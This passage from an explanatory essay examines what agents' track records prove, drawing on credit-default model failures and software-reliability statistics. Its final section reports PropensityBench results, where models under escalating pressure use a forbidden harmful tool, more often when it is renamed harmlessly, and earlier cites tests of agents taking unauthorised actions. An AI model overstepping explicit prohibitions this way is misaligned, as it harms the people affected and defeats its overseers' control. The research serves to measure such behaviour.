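The same thing could happen to AI agents only if they shared something that can fail and their records came from times when it was working. Many agents could run on the same language model, call the same payment service or receive the same faulty update, so their failures might be much more closely correlated than borrowers' defaults. Suppose the correlation were 0.5, a figure invented for illustration. An agent with an average failure rate of 2 per cent would then fail only about 0.2 per cent of the time in a typical period, which matches the record of the invoice agent described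 earlier, with 998 successes in 1,000. But in the worst period in 1,000, it would fail 57 per cent of the time.

The ranking of agents would hold only if they were about equally exposed to the shock. An agent with an average failure rate of 0.5 per cent and a correlation of 0.5 would fail 29 per cent of the time in a one-in-1,000 period. An agent with an average failure rate of 2 per cent but a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because it can switch between suppliers, would fail 8 per cent of the time. The agent with the better average would then be the worse choice. An operator would need to know what each agent depends on, which a count of successes does not show.

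### Forecasts that failed even with the future filled in

If default models failed only because the economy changed unexpectedly, they should predict defaults well when given the economic conditions that actually followed. Kiefer and Mayock (2020) tested this for the FDIC in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*. They used millions of American mortgages made from 2004 to 2016, including both loans that lenders kept and loans they sold. A loan counted as a default if, within two years, the borrower fell at least 90 days behind or the loan ended in foreclosure, bankruptcy or a write-off.

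Kiefer and Mayock fitted a logistic regression to the loans of a single year, using facts known at the start, such as the FICO score, the loan-to-value ratio and the borrower's debts relative to income. They then used it to predict defaults among the loans of every year in the data. Repeating this for all 13 years gave 169 combinations, which they ran separately for loans to buy a home and loans to refinance one. Their measure of accuracy, called expected-versus-actual or EvA, was:

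EvA = 100 × (expected defaults − actual defaults) ÷ actual defaults

For a regression, the expected number of defaults is the sum of the predicted probabilities for all the loans. A perfect forecast of the total scores 0. A forecast of no defaults scores −100, the lowest possible score, but there is no upper limit. A score of −50 means that twice as many borrowers defaulted as expected.

In a second version of the regression, Kiefer and Mayock added what actually happened over the two years after each loan to house prices and unemployment in the borrower's county, and to national mortgage rates. They call this "perfect foresight". These are some of the results:

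| Year of loans used for fitting | Year of loans predicted | Perfect foresight? | Purchase loans | Refinance loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2007 | No | −37% | −52% |
| 2006 | 2007 | Yes | −12% | −32% |
| 2007 | 2006 | No | +47% | +113% |
| 2015 | 2005 | Yes | −74% | −55% |
| 2005 | 2015 | Yes | +109% | +86% |
| 2009 | 2015 | Yes | +42% | +52% |

The regression fitted to 2006 loans predicted that about 67,000 of the 906,000 purchase loans from 2007 would default, but about 107,000 did. The predicted default rate was 7.4 per cent, so the 2007 loans looked slightly safer than the 2006 loans, which had a default rate of 8.6 per cent. The actual rate for the 2007 loans was about 12 per cent. One reason they looked safer may be that the share with fixed interest rates had risen from 78 to 90 per cent.

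Perfect foresight of three economic measures removed about two-thirds of the error for purchase loans but less than half for refinance loans. This supports the idea that the economy was a large part of the problem, but shows that it was not all of it. Some of the remaining error may have come from something other than changed relationships, because three measures cannot capture everything that happened to borrowers in 2008. Lenders are also unlikely to have forecasts nearly as accurate as the perfect foresight assumed here.

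The test was also easier for the models in one respect than real use would have been. It takes two years to learn how a loan turns out, so a lender in 2007 could not yet have fitted a model to the full results of its 2006 loans.

When economic conditions improved, the models overpredicted defaults instead. Without perfect foresight, the regression fitted to 2007 purchase loans predicted too many defaults in all other years, by 12 per cent for 2008 and 363 per cent for 2015. By contrast, predictions from the regression fitted to 2012 purchase loans were within 20 per cent of actual defaults for each year from 2013 to 2016, when the economy changed much less.

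In *Model Stability and the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, An, Deng and colleagues (2012) fitted models to subprime loans made in 2003 and used them to predict defaults on loans made in 2006. Even with a perfect forecast of house prices, the models could predict over 40 per cent fewer defaults than occurred. A bad house price forecast made the error larger, but the change in the relationships between the variables contributed more to it.

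Kiefer and Mayock also tried a random forest, which can fit more complicated patterns, in case the regression was too rigid. Even with perfect foresight, the forest usually predicted worse than the regression. For example, the forest fitted to purchase loans from 2007, the year with the most defaults, predicted only 543 defaults among purchase loans from 2015, but 9,619 occurred.

This is weaker evidence against machine learning than it may appear, because the forest's total depends heavily on a cut-off that may not suit other years. The forest sorted each loan into "default" or "no default" instead of adding up probabilities. Defaults are rare, so the researchers trained it on samples in which half the loans had defaulted. They then counted a loan as a predicted default if at least 70 per cent of the 2,000 trees voted that way, a cut-off they had chosen using loans from 2004. The data also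 contained few variables, which limited any advantage the forest could have had.

The result is also consistent with the random forest's success with Chinese borrowers, because that study measured how well the model ranked borrowers by risk, while EvA measures only the total number of defaults.

### When a small down payment became dangerous

The relationship that changed most was the one between the down payment and default. Kiefer and Mayock estimated how much more likely a borrower was to default with almost no down payment than with one of at least 40 per cent, other things being equal. They did the same for people with FICO scores above 800, compared with people at 550 or below. These are their estimates for purchase loans, in percentage points:

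| Year of loans | Share that defaulted | Effect of no down payment | Effect of a score above 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3.5% | +7.5 | −11.6 |
| 2007 | 11.8% | +17.6 | −36.0 |
| 2009 | 3.8% | +2.7 | −13.8 |
| 2016 | 1.8% | +0.9 | −4.8 |

As with the gaps between subprime score groups, some of this movement follows the default rate. Between 2007 and 2016, the overall default rate fell to about a sixth or a seventh of its 2007 level, and the effect of a high credit score shrank by about the same proportion. The effect of having no down payment shrank to about a twentieth. So the credit score kept most of its predictive power relative to the default rate, which fits the evidence that it still ranked borrowers by risk, while the effect of having no down payment weakened even relative to the default rate.

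This can happen without any change in how borrowers behave. Suppose two people each buy a $200,000 house, one borrowing the full price and the other $150,000. If prices rise by 10 per cent and either buyer loses their job, they can sell the house and repay the loan. If prices fall by 12 per cent, as they did on average in the two years after the 2007 purchase loans were made, the house is worth $176,000. The second buyer can still sell and repay, but the first is $24,000 short.

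The effect of the down payment on default is therefore the product of two steps:

effect on default = (effect of the down payment on the chance of owing more than the house is worth) × (effect of owing more than the house is worth on default)

The second step may stay the same for decades while the first changes with the housing market. A model fitted to years of rising prices would probably penalise a small down payment only lightly.

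Kiefer and Mayock used a survey that interviews the same American households every two years to measure how a household's mortgage debt affected its chance of later owing more than its home was worth. Around 2000, an extra 10 percentage points of debt relative to the home's value raised that chance two years later by about 1 percentage point. The same increase raised it by 3.8 points for households surveyed in 2007 and 5.3 points for those surveyed in 2009. Mortgage payments as a share of income were much steadier, and a household's share in one survey predicted its share in the next in much the same way throughout. A model built on inputs like that might hold up better when conditions change.

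But house prices don't explain all the changes in the table. The no-down-payment effect was larger for 2004 loans than for 2009 loans, even though prices rose by 21 per cent after the 2004 loans were made and fell by 6 per cent after the 2009 loans. The mix of loans also changed, with the government's Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insuring 7 per cent of the purchase loans in 2004 and 48 per cent in 2009. FHA loans typically have very small down payments, and the regression accounts for them separately, so its estimate for loan type may include some of the effect of a small down payment.

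For this mechanism to apply to AI agents, a trust score would have to use an input that is linked to failure only under certain conditions. A plausible example is how rarely an agent asks a human for help. On ordinary days, an agent that rarely asks may be competent, and a score that rewards this would work well. During an outage, the same habit could mean that the agent acts without approval. The weight on that input would then be wrong in sign as well as size, so the score could rank the most dangerous agents highest.

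A simple count of successes has no such weights, but anyone who relies on it still assumes that the agent that earned the record will do the next task. An operator can replace the language model behind an agent without changing the agent's name or score.

### Lenders who stopped checking

Both of the failures described so far could occur even if nobody used the score. But lenders also change how they work once they rely on one. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argued that this happened as securitisation spread. Securitisation means bundling loans and selling the payments to investors. About 30 per cent of new subprime loans were securitised in 1997, and almost 85 per cent in 2006.

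Investors buying a loan could see what the paper calls hard information, such as the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio. They could not verify soft information, such as a loan officer's impression that the borrower might soon lose their job or that the appraiser had overvalued the house. Collecting soft information took the lender time and money, so it was worthwhile mainly for loans the lender might have to keep.

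Suppose a careful interview costs $500, and one in 20 applicants with a certain score would cost the lender $40,000. If the lender keeps all its loans, each interview saves it $2,000 on average. If it sells 30 per cent of them at a price based only on hard information, the saving falls to $1,400, so the interview is still worthwhile. If it sells 85 per cent, the saving is only $300, less than the interview costs, so it makes sense to stop interviewing. Applicants whom the interviews would have screened out then get loans, and the default rate at that score rises even though the score and the applicants are the same.

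Rajan and colleagues could not observe soft information, so they looked for signs that it had disappeared. If loan officers use their own judgement, two borrowers with the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio will often pay different interest rates. The score and ratio explained about 3 per cent of the variation in interest rates on subprime loans in 1997, but almost 50 per cent by 2006. *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), the published version of the study, also reports that a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased. This would make sense if the rate had once reflected private knowledge about the borrower.

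The economists then fitted a default model to loans made in 1997–2000 and applied it to later ones. It predicted that about 6 per cent of 2004 loans would default within two years, but 13.9 per cent did. Falling house prices cannot explain this, because national prices were still higher two years after those loans were made than when they were made. Two checks support the explanation based on soft information. When the economists fitted the model to early loans and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation took off, the average error was close to zero. From 2003 onwards, the errors were larger for loans with little proof of income or assets, where a loan officer's own enquiries would have mattered most. Loans with full paperwork were common in many of the same neighbourhoods, so both kinds should have faced much the same local economy.

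House prices clearly mattered for loans made in 2005 and 2006. Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, and its average error was 8.3 percentage points for 2005 loans and 15.1 for 2006 loans. When they added the actual later change in each state's house prices, the errors fell to 4.9 and 6.1 points, so roughly half of the error remained.

The study compares periods with more and less securitisation, and uses only data on loans that lenders sold. Other changes in those years, such as more fraud or more lenient lending for unrelated reasons, could have produced some of the same patterns.

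Rajan and colleagues describe their finding as a form of the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that statistical relationships in past data reflect how people behaved under the rules and incentives of the time. If a government bases a new policy on such a relationship, people may respond by behaving differently, so that the relationship no longer holds. The relationship between a credit score and default depended on lenders also checking other information about borrowers. Once investors were willing to buy loans based on the score, lenders had less reason to check.

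More data would not necessarily solve this problem, because a longer history might mix loans from careful and careless periods, and its average would describe neither. Rajan and colleagues suggest watching for changes in incentives and making extra allowance for losses until enough new data arrive. The rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its model's predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 per cent, but only in November 2007.

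### Was securitisation the main cause?

Kiefer and Mayock find this explanation unsatisfying because models kept failing after the securitisation that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. Private firms' securities took in about 42 per cent of new first mortgages in 2006, but that market collapsed around 2008, and the share was 2 per cent in 2019. The regression fitted to 2009 loans still overpredicted defaults among 2015 loans by 42 per cent for purchases and 52 per cent for refinancing, even with perfect foresight.

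This shows that a model can fail without securitisation by private firms. It is weaker evidence that securitisation had little effect before 2008. The later model overpredicted defaults during a recovery, while Rajan and colleagues claimed only to partly explain an underprediction during a boom. Lenders also kept selling most of their mortgages after the crisis, mainly through the government-backed Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Ginnie Mae. Kiefer and Mayock suggest that lenders have less room to be careless when they deal repeatedly with a few well-informed buyers. That is plausible, but it means that the incentive to skip checks may have weakened without disappearing.

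Kiefer and Mayock do not reject the Lucas critique. They apply it to borrowers, whose down payments depend partly on how they expect house prices to change. If those expectations become less accurate, the same down payment can carry a different risk. Kiefer and Mayock also acknowledge that studies of the wider economy have found relatively little support for the critique.

Palmer estimates that house prices account for 60 per cent of the rise in defaults, and that changes in the types of subprime loan, together with related changes in borrowers that the data do not show, account for about 30 per cent. The effect of any loss of soft information would probably fall mostly within that 30 per cent, alongside the effects of riskier loan terms.

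Palmer's result is compatible with An and colleagues' finding that changed relationships mattered more than a bad house price forecast, because Palmer was explaining why defaults rose rather than why a default forecast went wrong. Palmer's model also used loans from before and during the crash, so it could estimate how strongly falling prices affect default. A model fitted only to 2003 loans had much less evidence of this effect, and supplying the right prices later could not fully correct its forecasts. The common shock was probably the largest cause of the extra defaults, and the changed relationships help explain why models underestimated its effects.

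The lenders' behaviour would have a parallel among AI agents only if people trusted a score enough to drop the safeguards it depended on. Suppose a bookkeeper reads every invoice before the agent pays it. The agent makes ten mistakes in 1,000 invoices, the bookkeeper catches eight, and the agent's record shows 998 successes. Because the score is high, the firm moves the bookkeeper to other work. The failure rate then rises from 2 to 10 in 1,000, although the agent is no worse and has done nothing to game its score.

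The risk would be greatest if whoever dropped the safeguard did not bear the losses, as with lenders who sold their loans. An online marketplace might earn a fee for each agent it places while its customers bear the losses from the agents' mistakes. As long as customers choose agents by score alone, the marketplace would have little reason to pay for checks that do not affect the score. A firm that bears the losses from its own agent's mistakes has a better reason to keep the bookkeeper, provided it realises how many of those 998 successes depended partly on the bookkeeper's work.

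## What can a clean record on small tasks prove about large ones?

Completing 2,000 small tasks without a failure is good evidence that an agent fails on less than about 0.15 per cent of such tasks. But this record may be no evidence about large tasks, however long it grows. It is informative about them only if whatever makes the agent reliable on small tasks also makes it reliable on large ones, and a count of small successes cannot establish that. This is true even if no bookkeeper was catching the agent's mistakes.

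### The rule of three

Suppose the agent fails each task with the same probability p, and one failure makes another no more likely. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

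p ≈ 3 ÷ n

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule of three to safety tests of language models. If a model gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful replies is 0.57 per cent. For 2,000 clean tasks, the bound is 0.15 per cent.

The 95 per cent confidence applies to the method, not to any particular agent. Suppose an online marketplace lists 1,000 agents, each of which fails on 0.15 per cent of tasks. After 2,000 tasks each, about 50 of them will have clean records by luck, and customers who hire only those 50 will get agents no better than the rest.

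Whether a failure rate of 0.15 per cent is good enough depends on the amount at stake. If a failure loses the whole amount, the expected loss is 1.5 cents on a $10 task, which is probably negligible, and $75 on a $50,000 task. In Sharif's draft payment scheme, an agent could reach a $50,000 limit after 625 successes. Even if it never failed along the way, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.48 per cent, an expected loss of up to $240 per payment. These figures also assume that the agent is as reliable with $50,000 as it was with $10.

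### Why very high reliability is hard to prove

Aircraft and nuclear engineers met this problem long before anyone built AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how far a period of perfect running should raise confidence in a program. For an observer who starts with no particular opinion of the program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is:

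t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. The beta formula behind many agent scores has the same property. After n successes and no failures, it puts the chance of another success at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Multiplying the chances for the next m tasks, updated after each success, gives the chance that all m succeed, which is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). An agent with 2,000 clean tasks therefore has a score of 0.9995 but about an even chance of failing at least once in its next 2,000.

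An often quoted requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer with no prior opinion would have to watch a billion hours without such a failure, or about 114,000 years, before giving even odds that the next billion would also be free of one.

An observer can reach a stronger conclusion by starting with a stronger belief, but then the conclusion comes mostly from that belief and not from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 clean hours, that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To do so, the observer must have put that chance at 46 per cent before the test began.

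Testing and fixing a program can still leave rare faults behind, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the failure-free hours before it are weaker evidence that the fixed program is reliable.

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) raises a similar difficulty for AI agents. It says that agents working alone in critical infrastructure would probably need to succeed between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent of the time, and that no agent came close. By the rule of three, demonstrating those success rates would take between 3,000 and 300,000 tasks of the relevant kind without a failure.

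Higher stakes also call for more evidence. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and who regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. To justify release, a clean test would have to shift the odds by a factor of 100 in favour of safety. If an unsafe model gives harmful replies 1 per cent of the time and an acceptable one 0.5 per cent of the time, the test needs 915 prompts. If the rates are 0.01 and 0.005 per cent, it needs about 92,000.

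### Two kinds of agent with the same record

All these calculations concern more tasks of the same kind. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it into a figure for another. Mechanical engineers can often predict how a structure will perform under a different load, since a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. But software usually fails because of a specific combination of events, not because some measurable stress is too high. An agent might pay a $9,000 invoice correctly and mishandle one for $10,000 because the larger amount brings up a second approval form.

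An invented example shows how little a long record can reveal. Before seeing any record, suppose we think there is a 90 per cent chance that an agent is safe everywhere, which here means that it never fails. We think there is a 10 per cent chance that it never fails on small tasks but fails on 20 per cent of large ones. Bayes' rule tells us how to update the odds that the agent is unsafe:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this record if unsafe ÷ chance of this record if safe)

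The odds start at 1 to 9. Either kind of agent would certainly complete 2,000 small tasks without a failure, so the ratio in brackets is 1 and the odds stay the same. With ten clean large tasks, the ratio is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, because an unsafe agent would rarely complete all ten without a failure.

| Record | Chance that the agent is unsafe | Expected failure rate on large tasks | Expected loss on a $50,000 task |
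|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% | $1,000 |
| 2,000 clean small tasks | 10% | 2% | $1,000 |
| The same, plus 10 clean large tasks | 1.2% | 0.24% | $118 |
| The same, plus 20 clean large tasks | 0.13% | 0.03% | $13 |

Another million small tasks would not change the second row. Ten large tasks reduce the expected loss by almost 90 per cent. Someone would need to supervise them, though, because there is about a 9 per cent chance that at least one would fail.

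Large tasks are informative here only because the unsafe agent often fails on them. If the unsafe agent failed on 1 per cent of large tasks, 20 clean results would lower the expected failure rate only from 0.1 to 0.083 per cent. Someone who made no assumptions about the kinds of agent would have only the upper bound from 20 clean tasks, about 14 per cent.

It is generally better to choose tasks on which good and bad agents would behave differently. Kaur gives the example of a testing campaign that would draw out harmful behaviour from 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. A clean result from one such campaign is as strong evidence that a model is acceptable as harmless replies to about 4,400 ordinary prompts, if an unsafe model responds harmfully to 0.1 per cent of those prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05 per cent.

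Even tests of the right task need an assumption to connect them to real use. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests of whether an agent can carry out a dangerous task, so failure is the reassuring result. In one of their examples, the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten tests of each. They ask how many attempts the agent could make in real use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 per cent. The test record supports at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

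Both answers depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which the tests cannot check. Here it means that the agent's chance of success at each step is never higher in real use than in the test, whatever has happened beforehand.

### When small tasks do carry information

The two-type example leaves out the most ordinary reason for failure, incompetence. An agent that misreads amounts or loses track of its instructions will probably make the same mistakes on small tasks, so a clean record is good evidence against such faults.

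Suppose we split in half the 10 per cent chance that the agent is unsafe. There is a 5 per cent chance that it is generally incompetent, failing on 1 per cent of small tasks and 20 per cent of large ones, and a 5 per cent chance that it fails only on large tasks, also at a rate of 20 per cent. With no record, the expected failure rate on large tasks is still 2 per cent. A generally incompetent agent has only about a 0.7 per cent chance of completing 500 small tasks without a failure, so a clean record of that length almost rules out general incompetence and lowers the expected failure rate on large tasks to about 1.06 per cent. After 2,000 clean small tasks the rate is about 1.05 per cent, and only evidence from large tasks can lower it further.

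Small tasks can help predict large ones if good conduct on both has a shared cause, and if an agent without that cause would sometimes fail on small tasks. Competence at reading invoices could meet both conditions, but willingness to wait for approval might not if approval for small payments always arrives within minutes.

An operator could look for evidence of a shared cause most directly in the agent's design. If ordinary code outside the language model blocks every unapproved payment, whatever the amount, then the same mechanism protects small and large payments, and the operator can inspect it. The operator could also check whether other agents with better records on small tasks went on to do better on large ones. This comparison requires many agents, preferably built on different models, and enough large tasks for some to have failed.

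Statisticians have formalised this kind of argument. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe earlier work in which an assessor states how confident they are that software is "no worse" in a new environment than in its old one. That confidence can matter more than the record. Suppose an operator is 95 per cent sure that an agent is no worse on large tasks, but thinks that if it is worse, it would fail on 20 per cent of them. The 5 per cent of doubt adds 1 percentage point to the expected failure rate, which is 20 times the 0.05 per cent that the beta formula gives after 2,000 clean tasks. To reduce that addition to 0.05 percentage points, the operator would have to be 99.75 per cent sure.

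### What tests of agents show about transfer

The evidence from AI agents is mixed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One of its two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 research and file-handling tasks at three levels of difficulty. The researchers made tools fail at random and changed details such as data formats. Models that handled these disruptions well on easy tasks tended to do so on hard ones too, which suggests a shared cause.

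This result is only weak evidence for transfer. Most models scored close to the maximum on these measures, so there was little variation for difficulty to affect. Accuracy did fall on harder tasks, and the gap between the strongest and weakest models widened. A hard question also differs from a high-stakes one, since a wrong answer on GAIA harms nobody.

*Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much sharper contrast. The researchers tested 13 AI systems on 100 invented scenarios in a simulated workplace with tools for searching documents, editing files and sending messages. In 26 scenarios, the main test was whether the system could carry out a legitimate request. In another 22, it had to avoid an unauthorised or harmful action, often despite a plausible excuse, such as a user's claim that the legal department wanted confidential data sent to an outside auditor.

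Eight of the 13 systems had perfect scores on the 26 legitimate requests, but their passes on the 22 safety scenarios ranged from 2 to 15. The median for all 13 was 5, according to the paper's table (its text gives a slightly lower figure). The eight systems passed 33 per cent of the safety scenarios on average, compared with 25 per cent for the other five. With so few systems, that difference could easily be chance.

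Qi and colleagues wrote many of the safety scenarios to deceive the agent, so their results are more relevant to adversaries than to large, honest tasks. A perfect score on only 26 scenarios is also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11 per cent. Still, anyone choosing among those eight systems by their record on legitimate requests could not have told the safest from the least safe.

More results from standard benchmarks would not necessarily help. Qi and colleagues argue that these benchmarks often leave out rare events with serious consequences, such as a chain of tool failures. They rated seven well-known benchmarks by their own judgement and found that two partly covered the severity of consequences and none made it a main target. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic. A modest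 sample of tasks may contain only benign failures, and its average loss will then look reassuringly low.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1 per cent. Their separate safety measure still understates differences in harm. It gives a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25 and the most severe a weight of 1, whereas a failed $50,000 payment loses 5,000 times as much as a failed $10 one.

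### Would the agent succeed if it tried again?

A trust score usually counts each task once, so it cannot separate an agent that would always succeed from one that happened to succeed that time. Rabanser and colleagues measured this by running every task five times. They calculated a consistency score for each task and then averaged the scores:

consistency = (2 × share of runs that succeeded − 1)²

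An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task, or fails in all five, has a consistency score of 1. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60 per cent of all runs. One always succeeds on the same 60 per cent of tasks, so it scores 1 and its operator can learn which tasks not to give it. The other succeeds in three runs out of five on every task, so it scores 0.04 and its operator cannot predict which attempt will fail.

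Consistency was low across all 15 models, even though the researchers removed deliberate randomness from their output wherever the settings allowed. The models tended to choose the same types of action in each run but carried them out in different orders. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Many models did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

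One success on a large task is weak evidence that an agent is reliable, even on that same task. An agent that gets a particular kind of payment right 80 per cent of the time will usually pass a single trial, but has only a 33 per cent chance of passing five in a row.

### When tasks are not independent

The rule of three also depends on failures being independent, which is often untrue. Suppose the 2,000 small tasks were invoices from 80 suppliers, with 25 from each. Invoices from one supplier look alike, so an agent that reads the first correctly will probably read the rest correctly too. Kaur uses a standard correction for this:

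effective number of tasks = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. If m is 25 and r is 0.1, the 2,000 invoices provide about as much evidence as 590 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.15 to roughly 0.5 per cent.

A clean record is more misleading when failures come in bursts. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing after a success, but a 99 per cent chance of failing again after a failure, perhaps because a service it relies on has gone down. In the long run it fails on about 1 per cent of tasks, nearly seven times the rule-of-three bound. Yet it has an 81 per cent chance of completing 2,000 tasks without a failure, because most runs of that length include no outage. If its failures were independent and occurred at the same long-run rate, that chance would be about 2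 in a billion.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, make reliability claims dangerously optimistic. In a follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, they found that a clean record can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with a few failures. This is probably because isolated failures are evidence that failures don't come in bursts, whereas after a clean record the first burst may still be to come.

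### A thousand agents built on one model

A company might run 1,000 agents on one language model and pool their records. If each agent has completed two small tasks without a failure, the company has 2,000 clean results, but the agents' records are not independent, because any weakness in the model is present in every agent. If all the results come from one quiet week, they also show nothing about how the agents cope with an outage. A lender with many borrowers but only a few years of data has the same problem.

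Suppose each of the 1,000 agents in the two-type example takes on one $50,000 task and has a 2 per cent chance of failing. If their failures are independent, the number of failures will stay fairly close to 20, as it did for the 1,000 independent borrowers. But if the model they share makes them all safe or all unsafe, there is a 90 per cent chance of no failures and a 10 per cent chance of about 200. The average loss is $1 million either way, but in the second case the company has a one in ten chance of losing about $10 million.

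Sharing a model does have one advantage. If the model alone determines whether the agents are safe, ten clean large tasks by any of them are evidence about all 1,000. A single failure is also a warning about all of them, so the company should not treat it as one agent's bad luck.

A shared cause can also make a series of safeguards fail together. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which one hidden condition determines success at every step of a dangerous task. If tests show a 10 per cent success rate at each of two steps, assuming independence gives a 1 per cent chance of completing both. The actual chance is 10 per cent, because whenever the agent can complete the first step it can also complete the second.

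Using a different model to check the first one's work should help, but by less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Littlewood and Strigini explain that programs written by separate teams still tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of invoices are hard, and each of two models fails on 20 per cent of those and on no others. Each model then fails on 0.2 per cent of all invoices. If their failures were independent across all invoices, both would fail on 0.0004 per cent of them. But even if their failures are independent only among the hard invoices, both fail on 0.04 per cent of all invoices, 100 times as many.

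The second model therefore cuts undetected errors to a fifth, not to a five-hundredth. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of software built in several versions, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence of some gain in reliability over a single version. A company would have to test both of its models on hard invoices to learn how large the gain is for that pair, and a record of routine work may contain very few of those.

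## Do AI agents act differently when stakes or pressure rise?

AI agents tend to break rules more often under pressure, in some tests many times more often. When only the stakes rise, they have behaved somewhat better on average, though some models behaved much worse on particular tasks. A model's score in calm conditions gives some idea of how it will rank under pressure, but a model that rarely breaks rules in calm conditions can still be among the worst.

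All this evidence comes from simulations. Researchers told the models that money, deadlines or lives depended on their choices, but no real harm could follow.

### A safe tool that keeps failing

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a position much like that of the invoice agent whose approval system was down. In its 979 scenarios, an agent has a job to finish in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, or a setting where AI systems could copy themselves or gain resources. It runs each scenario under each of six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tasks.

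The agent has two tools for the job, a safe one and one that its instructions forbid. The instructions name the forbidden tool and describe the harm it would do. The safe tool returns an error every time, and the agent learns that the fault is in the software behind the tool, not in its request. It can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool, which is the only one that will finish the job.

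The agent first receives only the task, which provides a baseline without pressure. Twelve messages follow, each adding more pressure. In the time-pressure version, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour, and the messages progress from automated notices to demands from top executives or board members. The other versions involve financial losses, shrinking resources, threats to restrict or replace the agent, offers of more influence, and weaker oversight. The agent gets up to 12 turns at each level of pressure, and the test ends as soon as the agent uses the forbidden tool.

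This table gives the percentage of tasks in which each model used that tool:

| Model | No pressure | Up to the highest pressure | The same, with a harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9 | 22.9 | 48.5 |
| o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9 | 55.4 | 61.9 |
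| o3-mini | 15.6 | 33.2 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 68.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6 | 66.5 | 83.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8 | 75.2 | 80.0 |
| Average | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of forbidden tool use under pressure, at 79.0 per cent. Even o3, which had the lowest rate, used the forbidden tool nearly five times as often as it had without pressure.

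The last column gives the rates after the researchers renamed the forbidden tool to sound harmless. In one scenario, `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access` became `enable_direct_log_access_mode`. The tool did the same thing, and the instructions still named it and warned of the consequences, but o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent. Dangerous tools in a real company probably have names more like the second.

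When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered no in more than 99 per cent of scenarios on average. Nearly all of them would have got full marks on a quiz about the safety policy, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain these results.

One weakness of the experiment is that pressure and the number of chances to fail rise together. An agent that resists to the end may take 156 turns with a tool that never works, and some agents might have given in even if the twelve messages had been neutral. The timing suggests that the messages mattered, since more than 90 per cent of the forbidden calls by GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B came immediately after one. But a neutral message might also prompt an agent to reconsider its options, so measuring how much of the rise came from pressure would require a comparison with neutral messages. Newer models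 have also superseded all 12 models tested, so these rates are not estimates for the agents that companies use now.

### When the rules make the goal impossible

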